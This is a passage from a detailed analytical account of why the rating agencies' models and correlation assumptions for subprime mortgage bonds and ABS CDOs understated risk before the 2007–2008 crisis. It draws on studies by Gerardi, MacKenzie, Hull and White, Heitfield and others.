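The industry's main database of loan histories, from the firm Loan Performance, went back to 1991. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) reports that the data included essentially no subprime loans before 1998. S&P's own database covered the RMBS it had rated since 1998. In one bank's sample, 29% of the loans made in 1998 had no FICO score, compared with 6% in 2002. Analysts also doubted that subprime loans from before 2001 were comparable with later ones.

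The period did include a recession. The delinquency rate on subprime mortgages doubled in six months in 2000 and stayed high for the next two years. Most investors lost nothing, even in the lowest investment-grade tranches, because surplus interest and surplus collateral absorbed the losses. But house prices kept rising throughout, so some borrowers who could not pay were able to sell, and lenders lost less when they foreclosed.

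While house prices were rising, the ratings had an excellent record. S&P rated 6,137 mortgage-backed securities AAA between 1978 and 2004. It later downgraded 0.5% of them, and 0.07% defaulted. Among the 4,826 it rated BBB, upgrades outnumbered downgrades by more than five to one.

Borrowers who can't keep up with their payments can sell the house or refinance if it is worth more than they owe, but not if it is worth less. A fall in house prices therefore causes few extra defaults while most borrowers have equity in their homes, but many once most do not. Some of this risk did not show up in loan records, because each refinancing paid off the old loan, which was then counted as a success. A homeowner who refinanced twice and then lost the house would appear in the records as two repaid loans and one default.

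The short record also affected the comparison between prime and subprime pools. In MacKenzie's illustration, the subprime pool has four times the default rate of the prime pool in a depression. A modeller could estimate such a multiple only from recent loans, most of them made while house prices were rising. Gerardi and colleagues' work on Massachusetts property records suggests that the multiple was not stable. In data from 1990 to 2004, people who bought a home with a subprime mortgage were 3.4 times as likely to suffer foreclosure as similar prime borrowers. With data through 2007, which included the start of the crash, the figure was 7.3. Gerardi and colleagues think weaker loans in the later years probably explain much of the increase, but allow that subprime borrowers may also be more sensitive to falling prices. If so, a multiple estimated in good years would be too low for a depression.

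### The price falls that S&P tested

In September 2005, S&P published a test of what a housing slump would do to its ratings. S&P assumed that over two years house prices would fall by 30% for half of the pool and by 10% for the other half. It also assumed that the economy would slow without entering a recession, the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, and a strong recovery would follow in 2008.

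In one test, S&P estimated that subprime pools would lose 5.82% of their value over their lifetimes, and it concluded that no investment-grade tranche would default or be downgraded. It repeated the test in May 2006, this time assuming a mild recession in 2007 and dropping its earlier assumptions of a rate cut and a strong recovery. It still expected no downgrades among A-rated bonds and few among BBB-rated ones, and it called the scenario "highly unlikely".

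The price falls in S&P's test were close to what happened, and its estimate of losses in the first three years, about 3.43%, was in line with the early results. But S&P underestimated losses in the later years, when most of them would come. Analysts at one large bank objected at the time. They ran S&P's scenario through their own model and got lifetime losses more than twice S&P's estimate.

Accounts differ on how diligently the agencies kept their methods up to date. Moody's later told Congress that it had been publishing warnings about subprime loans and adjusting its RMBS assumptions since July 2003. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), examined the agencies and in July 2008 reported significant weaknesses in how they had rated subprime RMBS since January 2004. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, said that firms without enough staff "often cut corners" (Langton,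 2008, *SEC finds shortcomings in credit rating agencies' disclosure to investors*).

According to Witt, one reason even a diligent agency would have been slow to change is that past data were almost always the only evidence nobody could dispute. An analyst who merely feared a fall in house prices therefore had little evidence to justify a stricter method.

### What analysts could have foreseen

Gerardi and colleagues split the increase in foreclosures into two factors. With *f* for foreclosures, *p* for house prices and *t* for time,

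d*f*/d*t* = (d*f*/d*p*) × (d*p*/d*t*)

The term d*f*/d*p* is the sensitivity of foreclosures to prices, and d*p*/d*t* is the path of prices. Analysts could have been wrong about either.

To test the sensitivity of defaults to house prices, Gerardi and colleagues built a default model of the kind the industry used, fitted it only to data from 2000 to 2004, and then supplied the actual house prices from 2005 to 2007. The model predicted that 9.3% of the loans made in 2005 would default within three years, compared with 7.9% of those made in 2004. The default rate did rise, but by far more than the model predicted.

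The Massachusetts records, which follow each homeowner through any refinancing, gave better forecasts. A model based on data from 2000 to 2004 accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures among people who had bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63% among those who had bought in 2005. Adding data from the 1990s, when many owners in the state owed more than their homes were worth, made the forecasts worse, and the model then accounted for only a third of the foreclosures among the 2005 buyers. Although the 1990s data covered a fall in house prices, they included few people who had bought with subprime loans.

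Bank analysts could see the danger even with imperfect models. Gerardi and colleagues read reports from J.P. Morgan, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Lehman Brothers, which they call Banks A to E to hide which is which. In April 2006, Bank C published charts relating past changes in house prices to delinquencies and losses. Extending the lines to a 20% fall in prices gives a delinquency rate of 35% and losses of 4% after two years. The actual figures for a group of deals from 2005 were 39% and 4.27%.

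Bank B went further in August 2005 and put probabilities on five paths for house prices:

| Scenario | House prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | Up 8% a year | 15% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% |

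Bank B estimated that the pools would lose 17.1% of their original value in the meltdown scenario. House prices fell slightly faster than that scenario assumed, and by 2008 market prices implied losses of 17% to 22% on comparable deals. The loss estimate was very good, but the probabilities Bank B gave its scenarios imply that it expected house prices to rise by about 5% a year on average. Its analysts did not discuss the consequences of the meltdown.

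Others were equally confident about house prices. In December 2005, Bank A called the risk of a national decline "remote" and noted that prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. Bank E had already challenged this argument by pointing out that inflation-adjusted prices had fallen many times.

Gerardi and colleagues conclude that most analysts understood how sensitive mortgage losses were to house prices but misjudged where prices were heading, while S&P underestimated the sensitivity. The economist Deborah Lucas, commenting on the paper, accepted the finding on sensitivity but doubted that investors' beliefs about prices could be inferred from the banks' reports. She argued that banks publish research to help sell securities, and that other financial indicators suggested many investors saw the risk and took it deliberately. Her objection is a good reason not to treat Bank B's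 5% as the market's estimate, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that a competent analyst in 2005 could work out roughly what a fall in house prices would do.

Even Bank B's optimistic figures were hard to reconcile with the ratings. A pool loss of 17.1% is nearly twice the 9% at which the average BBB− tranche of 2006 would have begun to lose money, and would wipe out the BBB tranches above it. On Bank B's figures, those tranches therefore had at least a 5% chance of default, compared with Fitch's ten-year estimate of 3.74% for BBB corporate bonds. The discrepancy is modest for a single bond, but the meltdown was a national scenario, in which BBB tranches from deals across the country would default together. An ABS CDO filled with them would lose most of its pool, and its AAA tranche would default too. The chance of that was also about 5%, roughly 26 times Fitch's estimate for a AAA bond.

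## Where did the correlation figures for CDOs come from?

The rating agencies based their correlation figures for ABS CDOs on expert opinion, a figure borrowed from corporate bonds and, later, the record of their own rating changes. They had almost no data to measure the correlation between one bond and another. Analysts at several banks could estimate what a national fall in house prices would do to mortgage bonds, but an analyst rating an ABS CDO had to express that risk as a correlation.

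### Why data could not settle the matter

For corporate bonds, modellers could estimate correlation from share prices, from past defaults or from the prices of tranched credit indices. MacKenzie shows that all three were largely unavailable to anyone modelling asset-backed securities.

Nobody can directly observe the market values of companies' assets, so banks such as J.P. Morgan used the correlation between share prices instead. A mortgage bond has no shares, and most ABS tranches rarely traded after the first sale, so they had no good price history to use either. Individual mortgages have no market prices, so researchers must calculate their correlation from records of defaults or losses, as *Correlation and Residential Mortgage Defaults* (2024) points out.

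Defaults on ABS were too rare to be much help in estimating correlations. A Moody's study of US defaults, reported in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Less Than 3% of Structured Securities Issued Since ’93 Go Bad*, found that they had many different causes. S&P had so few cases that it set its ABS default probabilities by scaling corporate ones to fit the limited record. According to *S&P updates CDO Evaluator*, S&P still had reservations about the sample size and the short history when it later revised those probabilities for version 3.2 of CDO Evaluator.

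Correlation is hard to estimate from a short record of defaults. In June 2006, S&P assumed that a BBB-rated ABS had a 0.488% chance of default within three years. Out of 1,000 such bonds, about five would default on average. Under the one-factor copula, the median number of defaults is about four if the asset correlation is 0.06, but only one if it is 0.3. Someone who saw a single default could not tell whether the bonds were highly correlated and had been through an ordinary three years, or were less correlated and safer than S&P assumed. Adding more bonds would hardly help, because the data would still cover only the same three years.

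Prices from a tranched index would have provided a market estimate of correlation. A tranched index is a standard list of bonds or companies on which traders buy and sell insurance against ranked slices of the losses. If insurance on the safest slices becomes more expensive while insurance on the individual bonds or companies costs the same, traders must expect defaults to cluster more. Modellers can use a copula to calculate the correlation implied by those prices. Dealers set up such indices for corporate debt in 2003 and 2004, but the first one for subprime bonds, the TABX, opened only in February 2007. By then arrangers had sold most of the ABS CDOs that later failed.

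### Moody's educated guesses

Moody's had to choose its default correlations first. In 2000, Gluck and Remeza wrote that the correlations were impossible to measure without meaningful default data, so they had relied on long discussions with Moody's specialists in each kind of ABS and on "a considerable degree of common sense". They promised to revise the assumptions if better data appeared.

Their paper describes the range of the correlations without listing them all. Pairs of investment-grade securities would rarely have a default correlation above 15%, while the highest figure, 40%, applied to BB-rated tranches of poorly diversified CDOs. Moody's inferred the correlations for CDO tranches by simulating defaults in the underlying pools, accounting for the assets and industries the pools shared, but it relied on judgment for mortgage bonds.

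Witt later gave the FCIC a table of the figures in use in 2004 and 2005. The default correlation between two investment-grade bonds backed by the same type of mortgage was 14%. It was also 14% between two credit card bonds, two aircraft lease bonds or two bonds backed by mutual fund fees. Such different businesses would probably not have produced identical figures if anyone had measured them. Witt understood the numbers to be "educated guesses" and added that "little data was available so little data was used".

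The 14% in Witt's table is under the 15% ceiling in the 2000 paper, but the table conflicts with the paper on another point. Gluck and Remeza wrote that bonds backed by home equity loans and bonds backed by manufactured housing (factory-built homes) were more correlated with each other than with credit card bonds. In Witt's table, their correlation is 3% with each other and 7.5% with credit card bonds. Swapping the table's labels for manufactured housing and prime mortgages would remove the conflict and leave the 14% within each mortgage type unchanged. It would also raise the default correlation between prime bonds and "B&C" bonds, the category that included subprime, from 3% to 10.75%. Witt warned that his table was not definitive and recalled slight changes after 2000, so the mismatch could be a mistake or a real revision.

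Gluck and Remeza assumed higher correlations for some pairs of bonds. They treated tranches of the same deal as a single bond, which amounts to a default correlation of 100%. For investment-grade bonds of the same type from the same issuer, they assumed "extremely high" correlation if the issuer sold both in one year, and somewhat less if the sales were further apart. They also warned that their assumptions would not hold if all the loans came from one state. Their guideline was that no state should supply more than 20% of the loans, with a higher limit for California, New York and Texas. Like the agencies' regional tests for RMBS, this limit gave no protection against a national slump.

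### Where S&P got 0.3

When S&P introduced CDO Evaluator in 2001, it set the asset correlation between two companies in the same industry at 0.3. It had tried to estimate correlation from the clustering of past corporate defaults but had too few cases. An interviewee told MacKenzie that S&P chose 0.3 partly because it gave similar results to the agency's previous method, "notching", which lowered ratings by set steps instead of modelling correlation.

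S&P then also used 0.3 for two ABS from the same sector. A 2004 paper by Francis Parisi of S&P suggests that the agency estimated its ABS correlations statistically, but MacKenzie's interviewee said that S&P had tried this and found the data too limited to give stable results. The interviewee also said that consistency with earlier practice again played a part. This account is easier to believe because the ABS figure was identical to the corporate one.

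At the time, 0.3 looked cautious. Parisi found an average correlation of only 0.06 between losses on pairs of US residential mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002. S&P assumed 0.1 between ABS from different sectors, while still assuming zero between companies in different industries. Later evidence on companies also made 0.3 look high. By December 2005, S&P had a much larger record of corporate defaults and relied on it fully. GlobalCapital's *Standard & Poor's CDO Evaluator* gives the resulting asset correlations as 0.15 within a corporate sector and 0.05 between sectors.

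But Parisi's 0.06 was a poor guide for a CDO model. It measured how the losses of whole pools moved together while house prices were rising. The model required an estimate of how likely BBB tranches were to fail together, and these fail only when pool losses are far above normal. Two pools can have unrelated losses in good years because their lenders or regions differ, yet a national slump can still raise losses in both enough for their BBB tranches to fail.

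Few people challenged S&P's correlation of 0.3 for ABS in the same sector. MacKenzie found sharp criticism of S&P's assumption of zero correlation between industries, but none of the 0.3 figure. The analyst Mark Adelson came closest in 2003, when he argued that the usual methods understated correlation and ignored its tendency to rise in a downturn. But his examples of higher correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.4, which includes S&P's figure.

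### Why Fitch's 0.55 was less strict than it looks

Fitch based its ABS figures on expert judgment. Its asset correlations within a sector ranged from 0.3 to 0.55, and it seems to have used 0.55 for subprime RMBS. Fitch's and S&P's models handled time differently, so Fitch's 0.55 was not necessarily much harsher than S&P's 0.3.

CDO Evaluator originally simulated the whole life of a deal in one step, while Fitch's Vector went a year at a time and removed the bonds that had defaulted. As far as MacKenzie could tell, each year was independent of the one before, so a terrible year did not make the surviving bonds more likely to default in the next. The chance of default in any one year is also much smaller than over the whole life of the deal. For both reasons, a model with yearly steps produces fewer mass defaults than a one-step model with the same correlation.

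Suppose two bonds each have a 5% chance of default over five years. With an asset correlation of 0.55, a one-step model gives a default correlation of about 24%. A model with five independent yearly steps gives about 15%, the same as a one-step model with an asset correlation of 0.40. By this calculation, Fitch was still stricter than S&P, but by less than half the difference between their raw figures. MacKenzie thinks the difference may have disappeared in practice. This is possible, because dividing the same risk into more steps weakens the correlation further.

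Fitch's stricter figure had little influence by the end of the boom in any case. Its share of CDO ratings fell from around 65% before 2004 to around 15% in 2006 and 2007, while S&P and Moody's each rated between 85% and 95% of all CDOs. (Most deals had at least two ratings.)

### What Moody's learned from its own rating changes

In June 2005 Moody's replaced its default correlations with asset correlations. Asset Securitization Report's *Moody's changes correlation assumptions* says the new figures came from a "Directional Ratings Transition Matrix", a record of how ratings had moved. Upgrades and downgrades are much more common than defaults, so they provide more data. If bonds of one type tend to be upgraded or downgraded together, a modeller can infer that they are correlated. Moody's then made additions based on judgment.

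MacKenzie gives a baseline correlation of 0.22 for two subprime bonds, with 0.1 added if they were issued in the same year. Witt, who helped write the June 2005 paper, gives 0.27 for bonds issued a year apart, including an addition for closeness in age. The two accounts agree if that addition was 0.05.

MacKenzie and Witt differ more on the correlation between sectors. MacKenzie reports values of 0.04 to 0.06, while Witt's table has 0.04 between mortgage types, 0.03 between mortgages and credit cards, and 0.01 for most other pairs. The disagreement hardly matters for a CDO made up mostly of mortgage bonds, because Witt's figure for different mortgage types falls within MacKenzie's range.

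Witt's table also shows how the new figures varied by sector:

| Type of ABS | Asset correlation between two bonds issued a year apart |
|---|---|
| Manufactured housing | 0.47 |
| Aircraft leases | 0.40 |
| Mutual fund fees | 0.40 |
| Subprime mortgages | 0.27 |
| Credit cards | 0.26 |
| Midprime mortgages | 0.24 |
| Prime mortgages | 0.22 |
| Commercial mortgages | 0.21 |

The three sectors with the highest figures are those that Witt singles out for large credit losses after the September 2001 attacks and the collapse of technology shares. Under the old scheme, all three had the same 14% default correlation as mortgages. The rating changes probably revealed high correlation only where many bonds had already gone bad. Subprime bonds had not yet been through a slump of their own, so their figure stayed low.

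The method was also somewhat circular, because a bond's rating changes when the agency's analysts decide to change it. If the RMBS analysts saw no common danger to mortgage bonds, their downgrades would not reflect one, and neither would a correlation estimated from those downgrades. The 2005 figures did rest on a more systematic study of the data than the earlier guesses, as Witt says, but the additional data on mortgages still came from years of rising house prices.

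To compare the agencies' figures, it helps to convert them all to default correlations. The last column does this for two subprime bonds that each have a 5% chance of default over five years:

| Agency and year of introduction | Type of correlation | Two subprime bonds | Equivalent default correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, 2000 | Default | 14% | 14% |
| S&P, 2001 | Asset | 0.30 | 9.8% |
| Fitch, 2003 | Asset, in yearly steps | 0.55 | about 15% |
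| Moody's, 2005, bonds issued a year apart | Asset | 0.27 | 8.5% |
| Moody's, 2005, bonds issued in the same year | Asset | 0.32 | 10.7% |

On this measure, Moody's assumed less correlation between subprime bonds after June 2005 than before. The old 14% is equivalent to an asset correlation of about 0.39. The copula that Moody's adopted at the same time was stricter than the binomial method for concentrated mezzanine pools, so the lower correlation did not necessarily make its CDO ratings more lenient. An Aaa rating would have required even more protection if Moody's had used the copula with the old correlations.

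### From many sectors to mostly mortgages

The agencies had chosen their early figures for "multisector" CDOs, which held many kinds of debt. According to Witt, a typical ABS CDO from 1999 to 2002 had 33% of its pool in RMBS, 25% in commercial mortgage securities and 10% in manufactured housing. The rest came from credit cards, car loans, student loans, aircraft leases and other sources.

After the losses on aircraft leases, mutual fund fees and manufactured housing, diversification across sectors appeared to have failed, and buyers wanted pools with more mortgages, which had an excellent record. Michiko Whetten, a credit analyst at Nomura Securities, said in GlobalCapital's *Delegates Fear Housing Market's Impact on ABS CDOs* that recent deals were 90% to 100% residential. She said almost all the ABS deals then being downgraded dated from 2000 and 2001 and had been hurt by heavy exposure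 to manufactured housing and aircraft.

This shift turned the correlation within a sector from a secondary input into one that largely determined the grade. In Witt's typical early pool, if the last third is spread evenly over six sectors, only about one pair of bonds in five comes from the same sector, so the correlation between sectors matters more than the correlation within them, as MacKenzie also notes. When subprime bonds make up three-quarters of the pool, a common share by 2004, well over half of the pairs come from the same sector, and at 95% nine pairs in ten do.

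The models did respond to the change. A pool with more pairs from one sector had a higher average correlation and, at Moody's, a lower diversity score. But Moody's sorted debts secured on American houses into several categories and treated some of them as almost unrelated. A large pool entirely of B&C bonds could not score above about 7. If half the pool was home equity bonds instead, the limit rose to about 12, because Moody's assumed a default correlation of only 3% between the two categories.

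Moody's kept essentially the same default correlations from 2000 until June 2005. It then replaced them with asset correlations, which, as far as Witt knew, stayed in use until at least September 2007. The agency knew that pools were becoming more concentrated. Its September 2005 paper on CDO modelling recommended the correlated binomial partly because that method could produce fatter-tailed losses, which mattered especially for CDOs concentrated in one sector. Witt had worried about concentration since early 2004, but his group had no research staff of its own, and the number of deals was growing by about 50% a year.

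Witt came to think the correlations were too low, but he says a large increase would have been hard to justify in 2005 because neither the historical data nor market prices supported one. Investors demanded more than 0.6 percentage points of interest above LIBOR on Aaa tranches of mezzanine ABS CDOs in 2003, but less than 0.3 by June 2005. Witt's point about the data is persuasive. The prices are weaker evidence because many buyers relied on the rating instead of studying the deal, so the low interest they accepted partly reflected their trust in the agencies' own figures.

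One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that using a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would have made mezzanine ABS CDOs economically unviable. The claim comes without a calculation, but the large-pool formula makes it plausible. With the same 5% default probability and 1-in-1,000 standard as before, and no recovery on defaulted bonds, a AAA tranche can make up 48% of the pool at an asset correlation of 0.3, but only 22% at 0.5. Real deals assumed some recovery, so their AAA tranches were larger, but a higher correlation would have shrunk them too. The arranger would then have had to sell more of the CDO as lower-rated tranches, which paid investors more interest. That would have reduced the profit, which came from paying investors less than the pool's BBB bonds earned.

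## How much error in the assumptions could a AAA grade survive?

The agencies had little evidence for their default probabilities and less for their correlations, so both were certain to contain some error. As the ratings collapsed, several economists tested how large an error could be before a AAA tranche stopped deserving its grade. They used simulated deals, where they could change one assumption at a time.

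### Small errors in default probability

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs, each with a pool of 100 bonds. Every bond was rated just below investment grade, with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and a recovery of half its value if it did. In each CDO, a junior tranche absorbed the first 6% of pool losses, a mezzanine tranche the next 6% and a senior tranche the rest. Coval and colleagues then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided that pool at the same points, much as arrangers built ABS CDOs from the BBB tranches of mortgage deals.

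With the original inputs, the mezzanine tranche of a first-level CDO had a 2.07% chance of default and a grade in the BBB range. The mezzanine tranche of the second-level CDO was AAA. The table shows what happened to the grades, leaving out pluses and minuses, when the bonds turned out riskier than 5%:

| Tranche | 5% default probability | 7.5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First level, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC |
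| First level, senior | AAA | AAA | A |
| Second level, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | Below the scale |

Raising the bonds' default probability from 5% to 7.5% would leave them in the BB range but lower the second-level mezzanine tranche from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche would lose half of its expected payoff, while the first-level senior tranche would drop to the A range but lose only 0.01% of its expected payoff.

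Some of these downgrades are less serious than they look, because the top of the rating scale is finely divided. Fitch's ten investment grades cover annual default rates from 0.02% to 0.75%, so a tranche can drop several grades and still be fairly safe. But a tranche that loses half its expected payoff was not safe in any practical sense.

*Securitisations* (2014), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, calls this amplification a "cliff effect". Suppose a pool would lose 10% of its value in a 1-in-1,000 downturn. A very thin tranche that starts to absorb losses at 11% loses nothing. If the loans are slightly riskier and the pool loses 12%, the same tranche loses everything. A thicker tranche covering losses from 7% to 15% would lose 63% of its value instead of 38%. An investor who owned an equal share of every loan would lose 12% instead of 10%.

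### What a correlation of 0.20 meant

Coval and colleagues say their baseline uses a default correlation of 0.20 between bonds in the same pool, but their results don't fit that figure. The junior tranche loses money if any of the 100 bonds defaults. They give this a 97.52% chance, so about 2.5% of their runs had no defaults. With an asset correlation of 0.20, a pool would have no defaults about 15% of the time, and the mezzanine tranche would fail 9.4% of the time instead of 2.07%. A default correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an asset correlation of about 0.5, which would fit even less well.

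The paper's label for 0.20 is almost certainly wrong. Treating 0.20 as the weight on the systematic factor *M* in the copula reproduces both published figures. That weight is √ρ, so the asset correlation is 0.20², or 0.04, and the default correlation is only about 0.01. The paper's higher settings of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 then correspond to asset correlations of 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. At those values, the large-pool formula gives the first-level senior tranche a 0.6%, 3.6% and 6.3% chance of failure, respectively, close to the A, BBB and BB grades the paper reports.

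When the paper's correlation setting rose from 0.20 to 0.40, the asset correlation quadrupled from 0.04 to 0.16, and the second-level mezzanine tranche fell from AAA to the B range. The grade was therefore less sensitive to correlation than the doubling of the setting suggests. But the starting point was very low. In *Credit Ratings and the Securitization of Subprime Mortgages*, Hull (2010) notes that international bank capital rules use an asset correlation of 0.15 for mortgages, close to the 0.16 that put the tranche in the B range. The tranche was AAA in the baseline only because the simulation treated the bonds as nearly independent.

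The simulation also treated bonds in different pools as completely independent, which is much too generous for mortgage deals.

### Which AAA grades were defensible?

Hull and White (2010), in *The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages*, allowed for correlation between pools and asked how much protection a AAA tranche needed under the agencies' criteria. For S&P and Fitch, they took the AAA criterion to be a chance of loss below 0.1% over five years, a figure based on Moody's records of corporate bonds.

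The AAA tranches of mortgage bonds typically attached at between 15% and 25% of the pool. Hull reports the minimum attachment points for 48 combinations of assumptions. The expected default rate ranges from 5% to 20% and the asset correlation from 0.05 to 0.30. The copula is either Gaussian or one with fatter tails, and lenders recover either a fixed 75% of each defaulted loan or a share that falls toward 50% as defaults rise.

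With an expected default rate of 10% and an asset correlation of 0.20, the Gaussian copula with fixed recovery requires an attachment point of 13.6%, well within what real deals provided. The required attachment point rises to 26.6% if recovery shrinks as defaults rise, and to 46.3% if the model also has fatter tails. The New Century deal's AAA tranches attached at 20.65%, not counting surplus interest, and that level is enough in 23 of the 48 cases. Hull and White conclude that AAA grades on mortgage bonds were "not totally unreasonable".

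That verdict depends heavily on the assumed recovery rate. If lenders always get back 75%, a pool cannot lose more than 25% even when every borrower defaults, so a tranche attaching at 25% is safe by assumption. New Century's protection is enough in only seven of the 24 cases in which recovery shrinks. Those cases are more realistic, since S&P itself assumed lower recoveries in its harsher scenarios. Even so, an analyst in 2005 could have defended the AAA grades with assumptions that were optimistic but not absurd.

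The grades on mezzanine ABS CDOs are much harder to defend. Hull and White modelled a CDO of 100 BBB tranches from different mortgage pools, each covering its own pool's losses from 4% to 5%. A parameter α sets how much of the correlation between mortgages comes from a factor common to all pools. When α is 0 the pools are independent, and when it is 1 a single factor drives defaults everywhere. The table gives the minimum AAA attachment point for five values of α, at an asset correlation of 0.10 within each pool:

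| Assumptions | α = 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 5% expected defaults, fixed recovery | 5.3% | 16.1% | 36.2% | 66.3% | 98.3% |
| Gaussian, 10% expected defaults, fixed recovery | 29.7% | 62.3% | 89.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fat-tailed, 5% expected defaults, shrinking recovery | 84.1% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In practice, AAA tranches usually made up more than half of these CDOs, so they attached below 50%.

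The top row is the fairest test of the CDO grade because its underlying bonds roughly merit their BBB grades. If a quarter of each defaulted loan is lost, a BBB tranche takes its first loss when 16% of the borrowers default. The large-pool formula gives this a 1.3% chance, slightly below the 1.8% in Moody's records for BBB bonds. In the middle row the chance is 14%, so the BBB grades are already badly wrong before the bonds are put into a CDO. But even when the BBB grades are sound, a AAA tranche needs 66% protection if α is 0.75.

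α was probably high. Large lenders' pools were already national, so a CDO had little regional variation left to diversify away, and Hull cites several studies in which default correlations rose during recessions. Mixing bonds from different years would have helped less than it seemed to, because Hillebrand (2010) found that successive vintages of subprime securities are correlated through house prices.

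One set of assumptions justifies the AAA ratings at any α, but it also implies that the BBB grades were far too low. If expected defaults are 5% and the asset correlation within pools is 0.05, the minimum attachment point never exceeds 10.4%. But a BBB tranche then has only about a 1-in-800 chance of loss, which is almost good enough for AAA.

*Illusory AAA tranches* (2014), a short companion to *Securitisations*, shows why BBB tranches move together much more than the loans behind them. Its example divides a million loans into 1,000 pools, each issuing a mezzanine tranche that covers losses from 3% to 7%. If at least one of two loans defaults, the chance that both do is below 3%, while the equivalent chance for losses on two mezzanine tranches is above 60%. The junior tranche absorbs scattered defaults, so only a widespread shock reaches the mezzanine tranche, and the same shock reaches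 all the others. A CDO of these tranches with a realistic attachment point could earn a grade of A at best.

The agencies' correlation figures implied a much lower chance of joint default than this. For two bonds that each have a 5% chance of default, S&P's asset correlation of 0.3 means that if at least one defaults, the chance that both do is about 8%. Fitch's 0.55 would make it about 16%, even without the yearly steps that weakened it. The comparison is rough because the default probabilities differ, but it suggests that a modest adjustment to the agencies' figures would not have been enough.

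### Why more years help and more loans do not

Better data might have improved the agencies' inputs. Heitfield examined how much data they would have needed in a deliberately easy case. An analyst knows that the Gaussian copula is correct, that the asset correlation is 0.20 and that 45% of each defaulted loan is lost. The analyst has to estimate only the loans' default probability, which is really 10%. The analyst sees the default rate on an unlimited number of loans each year for *T* years and uses the best possible unbiased estimator.

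Heitfield ran this 100,000 times for each length of record. The table gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the estimates:

| Years of data | Loans in the pool (true figure 10%) | Senior tranche (true figure about 0.9%) | Single loan as safe as the tranche (true figure about 0.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% to 16.6% | 0.03% to 3.50% | 0.31% to 1.92% |
| 10 | 6.3% to 14.5% | 0.12% to 2.66% | 0.44% to 1.59% |
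| 30 | 7.8% to 12.5% | 0.34% to 1.81% | 0.62% to 1.28% |

(A note in the paper says that the tranche attaches at 20% of the pool, but its default probability fits 18%. At 20% it would be about 0.5%.)

On Fitch's scale of annual default rates, 0.03% is close to AAA and 3.50% is in the B range. An analyst with five years of perfect data could therefore rate the same tranche almost anywhere between AAA and B. Thirty years of data narrows the range to between BBB and BB. That is about the same as the range for a single loan of equal risk after five years, so the tranche needs about six times as long a record for the same precision.

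The number of loans hardly matters because all the loans in a given year share the same economy. If an analyst averages the default rates of *N* loans a year over *T* independent years, the variance is the one behind Moody's diversity score, divided by *T*:

*p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] / (*NT*)

where ρ is the default correlation, about 0.08 in this example. More loans reduce the variance only until it reaches *p*(1 − *p*)ρ/*T*, while more years keep reducing it. With 100 loans a year for ten years, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. With unlimited loans it is 2.7. With 100 loans a year for thirty years, it is 1.6. A database of millions of mortgages from a few years contains a very precise measurement of those few years.

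The tranche then magnifies any remaining error. If the analyst estimates the loans' default probability at 12.5% instead of 10%, which is 25% too high, the tranche's estimated default probability roughly doubles, to 1.9%. Heitfield found that the standard deviation of the estimate was always more than twice as large for a tranche as for an equally risky loan. The gap was widest for tranches with the most protection or the safest collateral, the kind that earned AAA ratings.

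Real analysts were in a worse position, with only about seven years of subprime records in 2005. Heitfield treats years as independent draws, but a housing boom links one year to the next, so those seven years may have carried little more information than one or two independent years. Analysts also had to estimate correlation and recovery. After allowing for errors in these inputs too, Heitfield (2008), in *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations*, concluded that CDO ratings were "more preliminary and less informative" than corporate ratings.

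A longer record does not always improve the estimate, because the years it covers also matter. In *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, Luo, Tang and Wang (2009) simulated 25 years of corporate defaults, then fitted their model to only the last ten years or the last five. The ten-year version underestimated the 1-in-1,000 default rate the most, by 5.4 percentage points. This result comes from a single simulated history, so it shows only that a longer record can produce a worse estimate. Adding the 1990s to the Massachusetts foreclosure data also made the forecasts worse.

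Analysts could still have disclosed their uncertainty by giving a range of possible losses. *Forecasting mortgage securitization risk under systemic risk and parameter uncertainty*, a working paper, reports that a simple method allowing for both a common factor and estimation error gives ranges that include the losses of the crisis. But an honest range would have been wide, and a single letter grade cannot show a range.

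### A common cause outside the model

Luo and colleagues mainly studied a different error, that of leaving out a common cause altogether. Most models of corporate default link companies through observable factors, such as share prices and interest rates, but defaults cluster more than these factors explain. A "frailty" model adds a hidden factor that raises or lowers every company's risk at once, and infers its path from the defaults that the observable factors don't predict. In the simulated data, leaving out this hidden factor lowered the 1-in-1,000 default rate from 21.0% to 15.6%.

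Luo and colleagues then applied the model to 279 real CDOs issued between 1997 and 2004. For each deal, they compared the default rate that a AAA tranche had to survive under a rating agency's model with the rate under the frailty model. The frailty model's rate was higher by an average of 12 percentage points of the pool, which would have shrunk the AAA tranches by the same amount. Without the hidden factor, their model's rate was 7 points lower than the agency's, so the agency's extra caution made up for only part of the effect of omitting that factor.

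One of the deals, Independence I, held commercial and residential mortgage securities, other ABS and CDO tranches. Its AAA tranche had to survive a default rate of 29.2% under the agency's model and 51.8% under the frailty model. The tranche made up 74.5% of the deal, while the frailty model would have allowed 48.2%.

The gap between the two models helped predict which of the 103 ABS CDOs in the sample would later lose their AAA grades. Agencies downgraded eight of the ten deals with the largest gaps and none of the five where the frailty model was more lenient. But most deals were between these extremes, and the gap explained only 5% of the variation in how far agencies downgraded the AAA tranches. Luo and colleagues also took the hidden factor from corporate defaults, because they had no equivalent for mortgages, and their sample stops before the peak years of subprime CDOs. The 12 points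 are therefore better evidence that the agencies' models left out a common cause of defaults than a measure of how much AAA debt the later deals should have contained.

### Equal grades under stress

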